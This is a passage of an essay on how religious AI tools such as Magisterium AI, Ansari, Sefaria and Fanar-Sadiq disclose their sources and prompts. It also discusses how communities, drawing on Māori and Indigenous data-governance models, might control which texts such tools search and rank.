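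The number of documents also doesn't show how much authority each one has. A council's solemn definition binds Catholics in a way that a pope's weekly address does not, but each counts as one document. Ang (2025), whose article on the tool discusses the hierarchy of sources, argues that Catholic AI needs more than a database full of documents. A test in the newsletter Window Light found that Magisterium AI favoured recent magisterial documents, which was a problem for questions about what Thomas Aquinas thought. Users who knew how the program weighed a document's date and rank could allow for this preference.

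Some descriptions make the tool sound more restricted than it probably is. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) says that the "only sources" in the language model are 27,000 documents connected to the Church. A fluent model normally learns from far more text than that, so the limit presumably applies to what the program retrieves. In National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI*, Father Michael Baggot more carefully calls it a "restricted database of official Church documents". According to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, says that "the AI is not the Magisterium" and has no teaching authority, though people who see only the name could easily assume otherwise.

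### Ansari's published instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Kadous and colleagues publish Ansari's system prompt and call it "as much a normative artifact as a technical one". This description is fair because several of the prompt's rules reflect positions on religious questions.

The rule that places Ansari in the Sunni tradition would help a Twelver understand in advance why the tool is likely to treat temporary marriage as forbidden. But the rule is in a code repository and a research paper. In the App Store, Kadous and colleagues call Ansari "The Islamic AI assistant" and say it uses "trusted" commentaries and legal sources. They don't name those sources or mention that the tool is Sunni.

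To follow the rule against promoting minority opinions as mainstream, the model has to decide whose opinions to count. Suppose a husband says "I divorce you" three times in one sitting. The four Sunni schools traditionally treat this as three divorces, which end the marriage and bar the couple from remarrying unless the wife marries someone else first. Ibn Taymiyya treated it as one, so the couple could reconcile. His view is a minority one among classical jurists, but Egypt made it law in 1929 and other Muslim countries have done the same. A model will present his view as marginal if it counts medieval books, but may not if it counts modern family codes. Publishing the rule tells users that the tool makes this judgement, but not how it does so.

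The prompt also requires direct evidence for answers about what is obligatory or forbidden, which should discourage the model from inventing prohibitions. But jurists base many rulings on analogy or general principles. For example, no verse or hadith mentions tobacco, and scholars who forbid smoking argue from texts about harming oneself. A model that applied the rule strictly would make their ruling look weaker than they think it is.

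Users can hold the builders to a published rule. In a comment on MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms* (2025), Amer Rizvi, a teacher, describes asking Ansari about a hadith that Adam was sixty cubits (about 90 feet) tall. He thinks scholars should reinterpret a report that contradicts established facts. By his account, Ansari replied that the hadith "cannot be rejected by Muslims". Ansari's prompt instructs it to emphasise consensus, and most Sunni scholars accept this hadith because both al-Bukhari and Muslim include it. The prompt also instructs it not to declare one legitimate position definitively correct. If Rizvi quoted the reply accurately, Ansari treated the matter as settled, and he could cite the second instruction to challenge the reply.

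MuslimMatters calls Ansari's open code a "public recipe" that lets scholars check for hidden agendas. But outside services search the texts, and the public code doesn't show how they score them. The page for an earlier version, Ansari Project's *ansari-backend*, describes a command that queries the Qur'an, hadith or legal encyclopedia directly and prints the results before the language model uses them. A developer with the right access keys could therefore examine the ranking without knowing the scoring formula.

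Users can't tell how the tool will behave even from its complete prompt. Ansari's instructions forbid it to choose between schools, yet it leans Shafi'i on the test described earlier. Small edits to the prompt can also have large effects. Kadous and colleagues report that adding one page of instructions raised Ansari's score from 0.48 to 0.84 on a test of whether assistants hold an appropriate position when users press them to abandon it. Some of the same people built the test and the tool, but the result is still a good reason to want a record of every edit.

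### A record of changing prompts

Sefaria can change its prompts in real time, which helps it correct bad answers quickly. But a teacher who tests a question on Monday may get different sources in class on Wednesday and have no way to find out why.

Sefaria promises to be transparent about "where, when, why, and how AI is used". Its explanations describe the assistant's main rules, monitoring and feedback form, but don't mention a public log of prompt changes. The chatbot's public code may not show these changes either, because Sefaria says that staff can update the prompts without new code. Ansari's users are better off because its prompt is in a public code repository, which normally keeps the date and earlier wording of each edit. They could compare versions, as long as the published prompt is the one in use.

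Anthropic, which makes the model behind Sefaria's assistant, shows that a public record is practical by publishing the system prompts for its own Claude apps. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the archive goes back to July 2024 and calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish its system prompts (Willison, 2026). But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these updates don't apply to the service other developers use to access the model, so Sefaria's users can't learn from the archive what prompts Sefaria writes.

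Sefaria could publish a short entry for each change, such as "12 May: the assistant now looks for at least two views on questions of practice", with the reason and the previous wording. It might reasonably withhold instructions that protect the tool from misuse, but that doesn't justify withholding rules about which opinions to show.

### Choosing a school or seeing the answers side by side

Disclosing how sources were chosen doesn't change the answers a tool gives. A Hanafi who learns that a tool leans Shafi'i will still get Shafi'i-leaning answers next time, unless the tool also offers a choice of sources.

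The simplest way to offer users a choice is to let them select a school of religious law. Glama's *Azan-MCP* describes a prayer-time program that lets users choose the Hanafi or Shafi'i time for the afternoon prayer. Not counting the length of its shadow at noon, the Shafi'i time begins when an object's shadow is as long as the object, and the usual Hanafi time when it is twice as long. Magisterium AI offers an optional Scholarly Mode that adds works by theologians and philosophers to the Church's official documents. Ansari's developers once planned to have it remember which scholars a user turns to, and to let Islamic organisations customise it.

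A tool can also show the answers side by side. When the schools disagree about inheritance, Fanar-Sadiq returns separate distributions, such as one for the Hanafis and one for the majority. It uses a calculator with fixed rules instead of leaving the arithmetic to a language model. The calculator assigns the fixed shares that the Qur'an gives to certain relatives, gives what remains to other heirs in order of priority, and then adjusts the shares if they don't add up to the whole estate.

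Suppose a man with no children leaves $80,000 to his wife, his paternal grandfather and a full brother. The wife's fixed share is a quarter. Under the usual Hanafi rule, the grandfather excludes the brother, just as the man's father would have. Most other jurists would split the remainder equally between the two men in this case.

| Heir | Hanafi | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Wife | $20,000 | $20,000 |
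| Grandfather | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Brother | Nothing | $30,000 |

If a tool gave only one column, the choice of column would determine whether the brother inherits. With both columns, the family can see that the result depends on the school, and they know what to ask a scholar or a court.

Two columns aren't always enough. Suppose instead that the man leaves the $80,000 to his wife and one daughter, and nobody else can inherit. The wife's fixed share is now an eighth and the daughter's is half, so three-eighths of the estate, or $30,000, is left over. There are at least three views of what to do with it:

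| Who receives the surplus | Wife | Daughter | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter | $10,000 | $70,000 | Nothing |
| Both, in proportion to their shares | $16,000 | $64,000 | Nothing |
| The public treasury | $10,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The usual Hanafi rule gives the surplus to the daughter, and many jurists of other schools agree. The proportional division is traditionally attributed to the caliph Uthman, while early Maliki and Shafi'i jurists favoured the treasury. Abbas and colleagues include a spouse's claim to the surplus among the disputes that produce parallel results. But columns labelled "Hanafi" and "majority" would fit this dispute poorly, because jurists don't divide along those lines.

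The calculator is fairly accurate by one measure. Abbas and colleagues compared its results with inheritance fatwas from IslamWeb, using a language model as the judge, and 802 of 883 matched. In a second run with a different setup, 747 of 884 matched. The fatwas all came from one website, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the calculator gets every school's distribution right.

Fanar-Sadiq does not always give parallel answers. Its calculator for zakat, the annual alms that Muslims with enough wealth must pay, sets the minimum at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower. At invented prices of $100 a gram for gold and $1.50 for silver, the thresholds are $8,500 and $892.50. Someone with $5,000 in savings would owe 2.5%, or $125, by the silver standard and nothing by the gold one. The system uses the lower threshold because some scholars consider it better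 for the poor, which is a respectable reason, but a user who sees one total may not realise that another threshold was possible.

### Whether warnings change readers' conclusions

No experiment seems to have tested disclosures on believers using a religious tool. The closest evidence comes from Epstein and colleagues, whose experiments in 39 countries also tested ways to reduce the influence of biased search rankings. Support for the favoured candidate grew by 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with a warning that the ranking was biased, and 13.8% with a more detailed warning. If 50 people in 100 had supported the candidate before searching, about 70 would support them afterwards without a warning, 61 with the simple warning and 57 with the detailed one.

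The warnings also led people to spend more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating the results for each candidate removed the effect completely. So disclosure helps, but readers don't fully correct for a bias they know about. A builder who can fix the bias should do that instead of just disclosing it.

These warnings were also much more direct than most real disclosures. They appeared on the biased page itself, and the researchers knew the ranking was biased because they had designed it that way. A note on an "About" page that a tool uses Sunni sources would probably have a smaller effect, and a builder can't warn users about a bias that nobody has measured.

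The earlier experiments with source sidebars and links suggest that some kinds of openness might make readers less careful. A tool that advertises its published prompt could similarly gain the trust of people who never read the prompt.

### Who reads the disclosure

Few people will read a system prompt, since they rarely click on sources. But a disclosure can help people who never read it if someone they trust does. Willison arranged Anthropic's archive so anyone can see what changed between versions, and he wrote detailed notes on the differences. A teacher could do the same for a religious tool and warn a congregation about important changes.

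Everyone else needs a shorter version beside the answer. For a hadith tool, it could be "Sunni books only. Grades by al-Albani. 3 weak reports hidden." This takes seconds to read and can link to the full list. It should change with the question, because people soon stop noticing a message that is always the same.

### Shopping for a ruling

School selectors make it easier to collect the most convenient rulings from different schools, a practice many jurists forbid, and MuslimMatters advises Muslims not to use AI to find "loopholes". This is a drawback of selectors, though anyone can already do the same by visiting several websites. A builder can reduce the temptation by asking for the user's school before showing any answers and keeping that setting until the user changes it.

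Parallel answers are sometimes safer than a selector, as in the inheritance case. The grandfather gains $30,000 under the Hanafi rule, and the brother gains the same amount under the majority rule. If the tool has only a selector, whichever man asks the question can choose a school and show the family a single result. Parallel answers prevent either man from presenting his preferred distribution as simply what Islam requires.

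For private worship, nobody else loses money when a user picks the easier view, and a menu of schools suits people who already follow one. Newcomers have more use for seeing the schools' answers side by side, since they can't choose sensibly between names they don't recognise.

### Answers inside another assistant

Users may not see a tool's explanation of how its sources were chosen if they reach the tool through another program. Ansari is available inside assistants such as Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The host assistant sends a question to Ansari, receives an answer and writes its own reply. The user may never visit Ansari's website, and the host might shorten Ansari's answer to one sentence and drop its qualifications.

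One remedy is to attach the disclosure to each result. Glama lists an MCP server for IslamQA.org, which collects answers from 47 fatwa institutions across the four Sunni schools. The server supplies the mufti, school, institution and link with each answer, so the host can show that the schools differ. But if the host drops these details and writes only "according to IslamQA", the user can't tell whether the answer came from this site or from IslamQA.info, a separate site with a Salafi outlook.

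Another remedy is to give the host instructions for presenting the results. According to MCPBundles, a server called Islam Archive instructs assistants to show its results as returned and add nothing from their general knowledge. Such instructions are sensible, but the server can't ensure that the host follows them.

Questions about a religion sometimes don't reach the religious tool. On the Fanar platform, a classifier sends questions about Islam to Fanar-Sadiq and everything else to general assistants. In a test on 1,716 questions, it recognised 92.4% of the Islamic ones, so about one in thirteen of them would have gone to a general assistant. The platform could name the system that wrote each answer, so that users don't assume an answer came from Fanar-Sadiq's sources when it didn't.

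## Giving the community control of the collection

Even after full disclosure, the builder still makes every decision about the tool. Community control gives adherents some of those decisions. It can be weak or strong, and the usual arrangements are roughly these:

| Form of control | Who adds and removes texts | Who chooses the grades | Who sets the ranking | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
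| Feedback form | Staff | Staff | Staff | Write in again |
| Advisory scholars | Staff, after advice | Staff, after advice | Staff | An adviser can object publicly or resign |
| Editorial board with seats for each school | The board, by vote | The board, or each school for its own texts | Staff, under the board's rules | A second vote or a separate panel |
| Community ownership | The community's governing body | The same body | Whoever that body licenses | The community's own procedures |
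| Open data | Each group, for its own copy | Each group | Each group | Build another version |

Sefaria uses a feedback form and promises to make it easy for users to flag problems with its AI features for staff to review. This works for a wrong citation, but users can't easily flag a text they don't know is missing. Sefaria's collection policy doesn't specify who makes the final decision on a text or how to appeal it.

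Advisory scholars are more likely to notice a gap in the collection. But like the pandits in the East India Company's courts, they answer only the questions they are asked. If a company asks its advisers only whether a hadith collection is authentic, they may never get to say that the tool also needs the commentaries.

A board that controls the texts but leaves the ranking to engineers can also have less power than it thinks. Even if it adds every book a small school asks for, slightly lower similarity scores could keep those books off the results page.

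*Vavanagi* (2026) proposes a similar scale for language technology, with five levels from consulting a community to letting it govern the work. It describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Community members started and designed the project, and they control its data. Volunteers translate sentences between English and Hula, and elders review the translations.

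### Principles and labels

Indigenous peoples have the most developed working models of community control over data. Many of them start from the CARE principles, which ELOKA, an Arctic data programme, traces to a workshop in Botswana in November 2018. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* gives the four parts:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: others must recognise their rights in the data and respect their authority over it.
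- Responsibility: people who work with the data must share how they use it to support self-determination and collective benefit.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

The CARE principles complement an older set called FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive could satisfy FAIR by putting a tribe's songs online for anyone to download. Under CARE, it would also have to ask whether the tribe wants that. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* adds that the authority extends to Indigenous governing bodies. But CARE contains no procedure for deciding which body has that authority, so it doesn't help if two clans claim the same song.

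Local Contexts, a nonprofit registered in the Navajo Nation, offers a more practical method. It provides digital labels that a community can attach to its material in museums, libraries and databases. Each label has a standard icon, a permanent identifier, and a title and description that the community can rewrite. A museum can't apply a label, but it can add a Notice, which has fixed wording and is often a placeholder until the community decides what to do.

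According to Local Contexts, only authorised representatives can apply a community's labels. Some communities have a committee for this, while others send proposed labels to a tribal council. A researcher who belongs to the community has to work through its representatives. Local Contexts also has a label for material that several communities share, and its template text requires them to decide collectively how outsiders may use it. The template doesn't cover what happens if they disagree.

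A museum can download a label or connect its website to the live version. With a live connection, the text updates whenever the community changes it. The same kind of connection would be useful for hadith grades, since an app could pick up a website's corrections automatically.

*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) gives examples of labels in use. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in northeastern North America, have labelled recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Three Māori tribes have labelled records in a national biodiversity database. But the labels aren't legally enforceable, so they mostly help institutions that already want to do the right thing. Local Contexts reported in January 2026 that the engineering body IEEE had adopted a recommended practice on disclosing the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. That could make labels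 harder to overlook, but following the practice is voluntary.

### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation, uses a contract. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, Te Hiku belongs collectively to five tribes of the Far North. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts that in 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, and then had to take explicit steps to keep companies from getting the recordings. In *Indigenous ASR* (2020), Mahelona and Jones, who run Te Hiku, say it used the recordings to build the first speech recogniser for Māori. The recogniser now speeds up transcription of archives of native speakers.

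The licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship. It exists in several versions, and two of them distribute control differently.

One version of the Kaitiakitanga License covers the API through which other organisations' programs use Te Hiku's language tools. Anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai, the agreement prohibits surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever sends data through the API remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

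Another version of the licence covers Rongo, a pronunciation app. Under it, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings people share through the app, and may use them to improve its models for purposes that fit the licence. A tribal archive that sends in old interviews therefore keeps more control than an app user does. That may be sensible, because Te Hiku couldn't negotiate with every user, but it means "community control" can be control by one organisation on the community's behalf.

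Other organisations have adopted the licence. Digital.govt.nz describes a government lab that uses it by default for cultural content and embeds the terms in images, reports and videos so that people don't lose them. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) applies it to all its data. Te Hiku's agreement with RNZ bars reuse of the material beyond what the parties agreed, and requires a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that have fallen out of use. A religious community could ask for a similar review of how a tool handles its school's vocabulary.

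Other Māori projects have gone further. Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) describes a specification, led by Karaitiana Taiuru, with 80 mandatory requirements for developers. The specification sorts data into three classes: *noa* data can go into an AI system, *tapu* data can go in only after consultation with its guardians, and *rāhui* data must stay offline. Such a scheme would fit some religious texts, such as certain Tibetan Buddhist tantras that are traditionally for people whose teacher has initiated them.

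Under Taiuru's framework, Māori can also withdraw their data if a system turns out to be biased against them. This right is easier to honour in a surfacing tool than in a trained model, because a builder can delete a book from the corpus so that later searches won't find it, but can't reliably remove what a model has learned from the book.

A community has the strongest control over its texts when it alone holds the encryption keys. RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) reports on a service that encrypts each group's files so that only the group can decrypt them. A search program can't index text it can't decrypt, so this suits texts that a community wants to keep out of AI tools altogether.

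### Where a world religion differs

Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, and Kukutai notes that the vast majority record a tribal affiliation in the census. They also have a treaty that upholds their authority over their treasures, and a national forum of tribal leaders. Islam has roughly two billion adherents and no body that could sign a licence for all of them. The comparison with Māori works better for the Catholic Church, which has a central authority, or for a single congregation.

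A religious community also can't control its scriptures by withholding them, because people have been copying texts like the Qur'an and the Talmud for centuries. Te Hiku can withhold its recordings because nobody else has them. A religious community can still own newer work, such as a translation, a set of grades or a corrected digital edition.

More importantly, the licence mainly protects Māori from outsiders. The disputes about the dairy spoon, the face veil and temporary marriage are between believers, and a clause against data mining does not resolve them.

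Māori also disagree among themselves about representation. Taiuru has proposed five more licences, based on Te Hiku's, that take account of traditional Māori law on ownership and social hierarchy. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa's first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), the writer Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes worries that big companies' models will replace the tribes' dialects with one standard Māori, and she wants young people to take part in decisions about AI. Te Ao Māori News (2026) also reports that the University of Waikato has developed a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. If a people of under a million needs separate voices and licences, a single board looks very unlikely to satisfy all Muslims.

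### What others build from Sefaria's texts

Sefaria and Te Hiku both treat their material as a collective inheritance. Sefaria concludes that the texts belong to everyone, so anyone should be able to download the entire database. Te Hiku draws the opposite conclusion, explaining in its licence that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open tools and data, so opening them would help others to colonise Māori digitally. The difference makes sense because yeshivas lose nothing they had if a company trains a model on the Talmud, but a company that trained on Te Hiku's recordings could sell Māori language lessons back to Māori.

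By 2023, Sefaria had invested about $30 million and employed more than 30 people full-time, according to Foer. Few denominations could afford that, but all of them can reuse the result. Foer names three projects that do: AlHaTorah; Chabad.org, the website of a Hasidic movement; and AllDaf, the Orthodox Union's app for studying a page of Talmud each day.

According to Sefaria's partial list of outside projects, AllDaf takes its English translation of the Talmud from Sefaria, and AlHaTorah takes biblical commentaries. Hadran, an organisation that encourages women to study Talmud, uses Sefaria's text in its classes. These groups can share a text without meeting, even though they might struggle to agree on the members of an editorial board.

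The list has 30 entries under "AI Projects". One answers only from Maimonides' law code. Another, Yanki, offers strictly observant Jews a filtered app built on "traditional halakhic values". AI Torah advertises instant answers to any question about Jewish law and life. Sefaria forbids its own assistant to give rulings, but other people can use its open data to build tools that do. Sefaria says it isn't affiliated with these developers, and it directs users with problems to them. So a user who thinks Yanki has filtered out too much can only appeal to Yanki's developers or build another tool.

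Open data gives a group strong control only if it has a programmer. It also includes only what Sefaria already has, so a community whose books nobody has digitised gets only other people's texts. Most of Sefaria's translations come from agreements with publishers, so a builder should check the terms of each one before copying it.

### Boards that approve texts

Religious authorities have long approved books, and the Catholic procedure is the most explicit. Under canon law, editions of the Bible need approval from the Holy See or a bishops' conference, and certain other religious books need a bishop's permission. A censor gives a written opinion, and a bishop who refuses permission must give the author his reasons.

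Under the same law, approval of a book does not cover new editions or translations. An AI tool changes much more often than a book. If a board had approved Magisterium AI's corpus in 2024, a user could infer very little from that approval about the much larger corpus the tool has now. A board would have to either approve dated versions, or approve some kinds of change in advance, such as correcting scanning errors, and review other changes one by one.

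We found no board with the power to approve or reject an AI tool's sources in 2025 or 2026. Scholars advise Longbeard on Magisterium AI, but no public rule seems to let them veto a text.

Islamic banking shows the risks of using a board of scholars. Many Islamic banks have such a board to certify that their products comply with Islamic law. The bank usually chooses and pays the scholars, and a few famous scholars have sat on dozens of boards. A software company could easily end up with the same arrangement, since it would want names that its users recognise.

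### Who speaks for the community

The main objection to community control is that it can give one faction the power to remove another's texts. Foer writes that Jews "don't even agree about who they're allowed to disagree with" and mentions the French rabbis who banned Maimonides in the thirteenth century. Maimonides' law code is now among the most studied works in Judaism. The ban would have been much harder to reverse if those rabbis had controlled the only library.

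Seats for each school don't solve this by themselves. Take schools A, B and C again, with 30%, 50% and 20% of the adherents, and suppose A and B want to remove C's books:

| Seats on the board | Votes A and B have | Simple majority | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to adherents: 3, 5 and 2 | 8 of 10 | 6 needed, books removed | 8 needed, books removed |
| Equal: 3, 3 and 3 | 6 of 9 | 5 needed, books removed | 7 needed, books kept |

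C's books are safe only if A, B and C have equal seats and removing a book takes a three-quarters vote. The three-quarters rule would also protect a forgery that C refused to give up. If adding a book also took a three-quarters vote, either A or B alone could block every new book from C. It should therefore be easy to add a text and hard to remove one.

Small schools first have to get onto the board. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but most Muslim authorities say they are not, and Pakistan's constitution has classified them as non-Muslims since 1974. Before it meets, a board with a seat for every Muslim school has to decide whether to include Ahmadis.

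Women can be missing from a collection even when no rule excludes them. Sefaria's library had 183 million words by 2018, but its first female commentator, Nechama Leibowitz, joined the core library only in 2019. The first woman on its list of Talmud commentators, Judith Hauptman, followed in 2021, after Sefaria had overcome copyright obstacles. It added *The Torah: A Women's Commentary* in 2024. This is presumably mainly because men wrote nearly all the classical commentaries. But a board that reserves its seats for recognised authorities would also have no women in communities where only men can be authorities, and its members might see less reason to pay for modern books by women.

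Dissenters often have no institution to represent them. Local Contexts' rule that only representatives can apply labels makes sense for a tribe that doesn't want one member to license its sacred songs. The same rule would have served Ibn Taymiyya badly. The authorities in Damascus imprisoned him for several months in 1320 because he kept issuing fatwas on divorce after they had forbidden him to. A board of his contemporaries would probably have left out his view of triple divorce, which Egypt later made law.

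A convert's membership in the community may be disputed. Orthodox rabbis generally don't recognise Reform conversions, so the same person could vote in one Jewish board's elections and not count as a Jew for another. A new convert may also have no school to represent them, although converts often need a search tool more than people who grew up with the practice.

The problems with community control don't make a company's control neutral. The company's staff also decide whose texts to include, and users had no say in choosing the staff. The objection to community control is strongest when a board controls the only copy of the texts, and much weaker when outvoted groups have some protection.

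### Protecting those who lose the vote

A right of inclusion lets each group add texts without the others' consent. It would have let Maimonides' supporters add his books over the French rabbis' objections. Including a text takes little storage, but it guarantees only that a search could find the text. Without a rule about ranking, a large school can fill the results page with its own books without violating the small school's right of inclusion.

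When a board rejects a text or a grade, it can publish the minority's reasons beside the decision, as the rabbis did in Eduyot, so that a later board can take them up again. This does little to help someone who needs an answer now, and a member who expects trouble at home may not want a dissent published under their name.

Competing editions let a group that loses every vote leave and take a copy of the texts. Otzar HaChochma's two editions show demand for this, though both come from one company. But each camp may end up with its own corpus and rarely read the other side's books. Smaller groups also lose the benefit of shared work. If ten groups copy a database and one of them corrects a garbled line about milk, the other nine keep the error until they import the correction.

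These problems would be smaller if every edition started from one open collection, in which each text has a permanent identifier, and each group only added or hid texts. A program could then list the differences between any two editions, so other people could find out if a group hid a book. The group could still refuse to tell its own users about the differences, but a teacher or journalist could publish them.

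### Dividing the decisions for one imagined tool

Suppose the mosques of one English city want a free tool for hadith and Islamic law. Some are Hanafi, some Shafi'i, some Salafi, and one is Twelver. Each of the four groups appoints a three-person panel with at least one woman. A joint council has 12 members, two from each panel and four drawn by lot from users who volunteer. One of the places filled by lot is reserved for a convert.

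| Decision | Who decides | Limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a text | Any panel, or 50 users with one scholar who vouches for the edition | Nobody else can veto it | Anyone can challenge the accuracy of the edition |
| Removing a text | The panel or users who added it | Others can remove it only if all four panels agree that it is fabricated | The title and the reason stay on a public list |
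| Grading a hadith | Each panel for itself | No grade hides a report by default | Back to the panel, which prints any dissent |
| Ranking | The council sets the rule and engineers apply it | The best relevant passage from each panel's books appears first | Any panel can order an audit |
| Instructions to the model | Staff, who can act the same day | Staff publish every change | The council can reverse it within 30 days |
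| Admitting a new panel | The council | Five of the 12 votes are enough | Apply again after a year |

Suppose 50 users and a scholar add Laleh Bakhtiar's translation of the Qur'an, which translates part of verse 4:34 as "go away from them." The Salafi panel considers this a serious mistranslation and wants the book removed. The rules don't allow that, because the other panels don't agree that the book is fabricated, and mistranslation is a different charge. The panel can attach a short objection, which readers will see under the verse.

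The users soon notice that this translation, which they had a right to add, almost never appears. The ranking rule gives the first places to passages from the panels' books, and no panel added it. The council could fix this by reserving one more place for texts that users have added, and the next audit should check whether the translation then appears for questions about the verse.

An Ahmadi congregation then asks for a panel and gets three of the five votes it needs. It can still add its books if it finds 50 users and a willing scholar, or it can copy the open data and build its own tool. Suppose it adds its books, and the Salafi mosques object so strongly that they leave with a copy of the data. They now make every decision themselves, so their new tool hides the Twelver books as well as the Ahmadi ones. Anyone can compare the two collections and list what is missing. But a Salafi convert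 who asks the new tool about temporary marriage won't find the reports in which the imams permit it, unless someone shows her the list.
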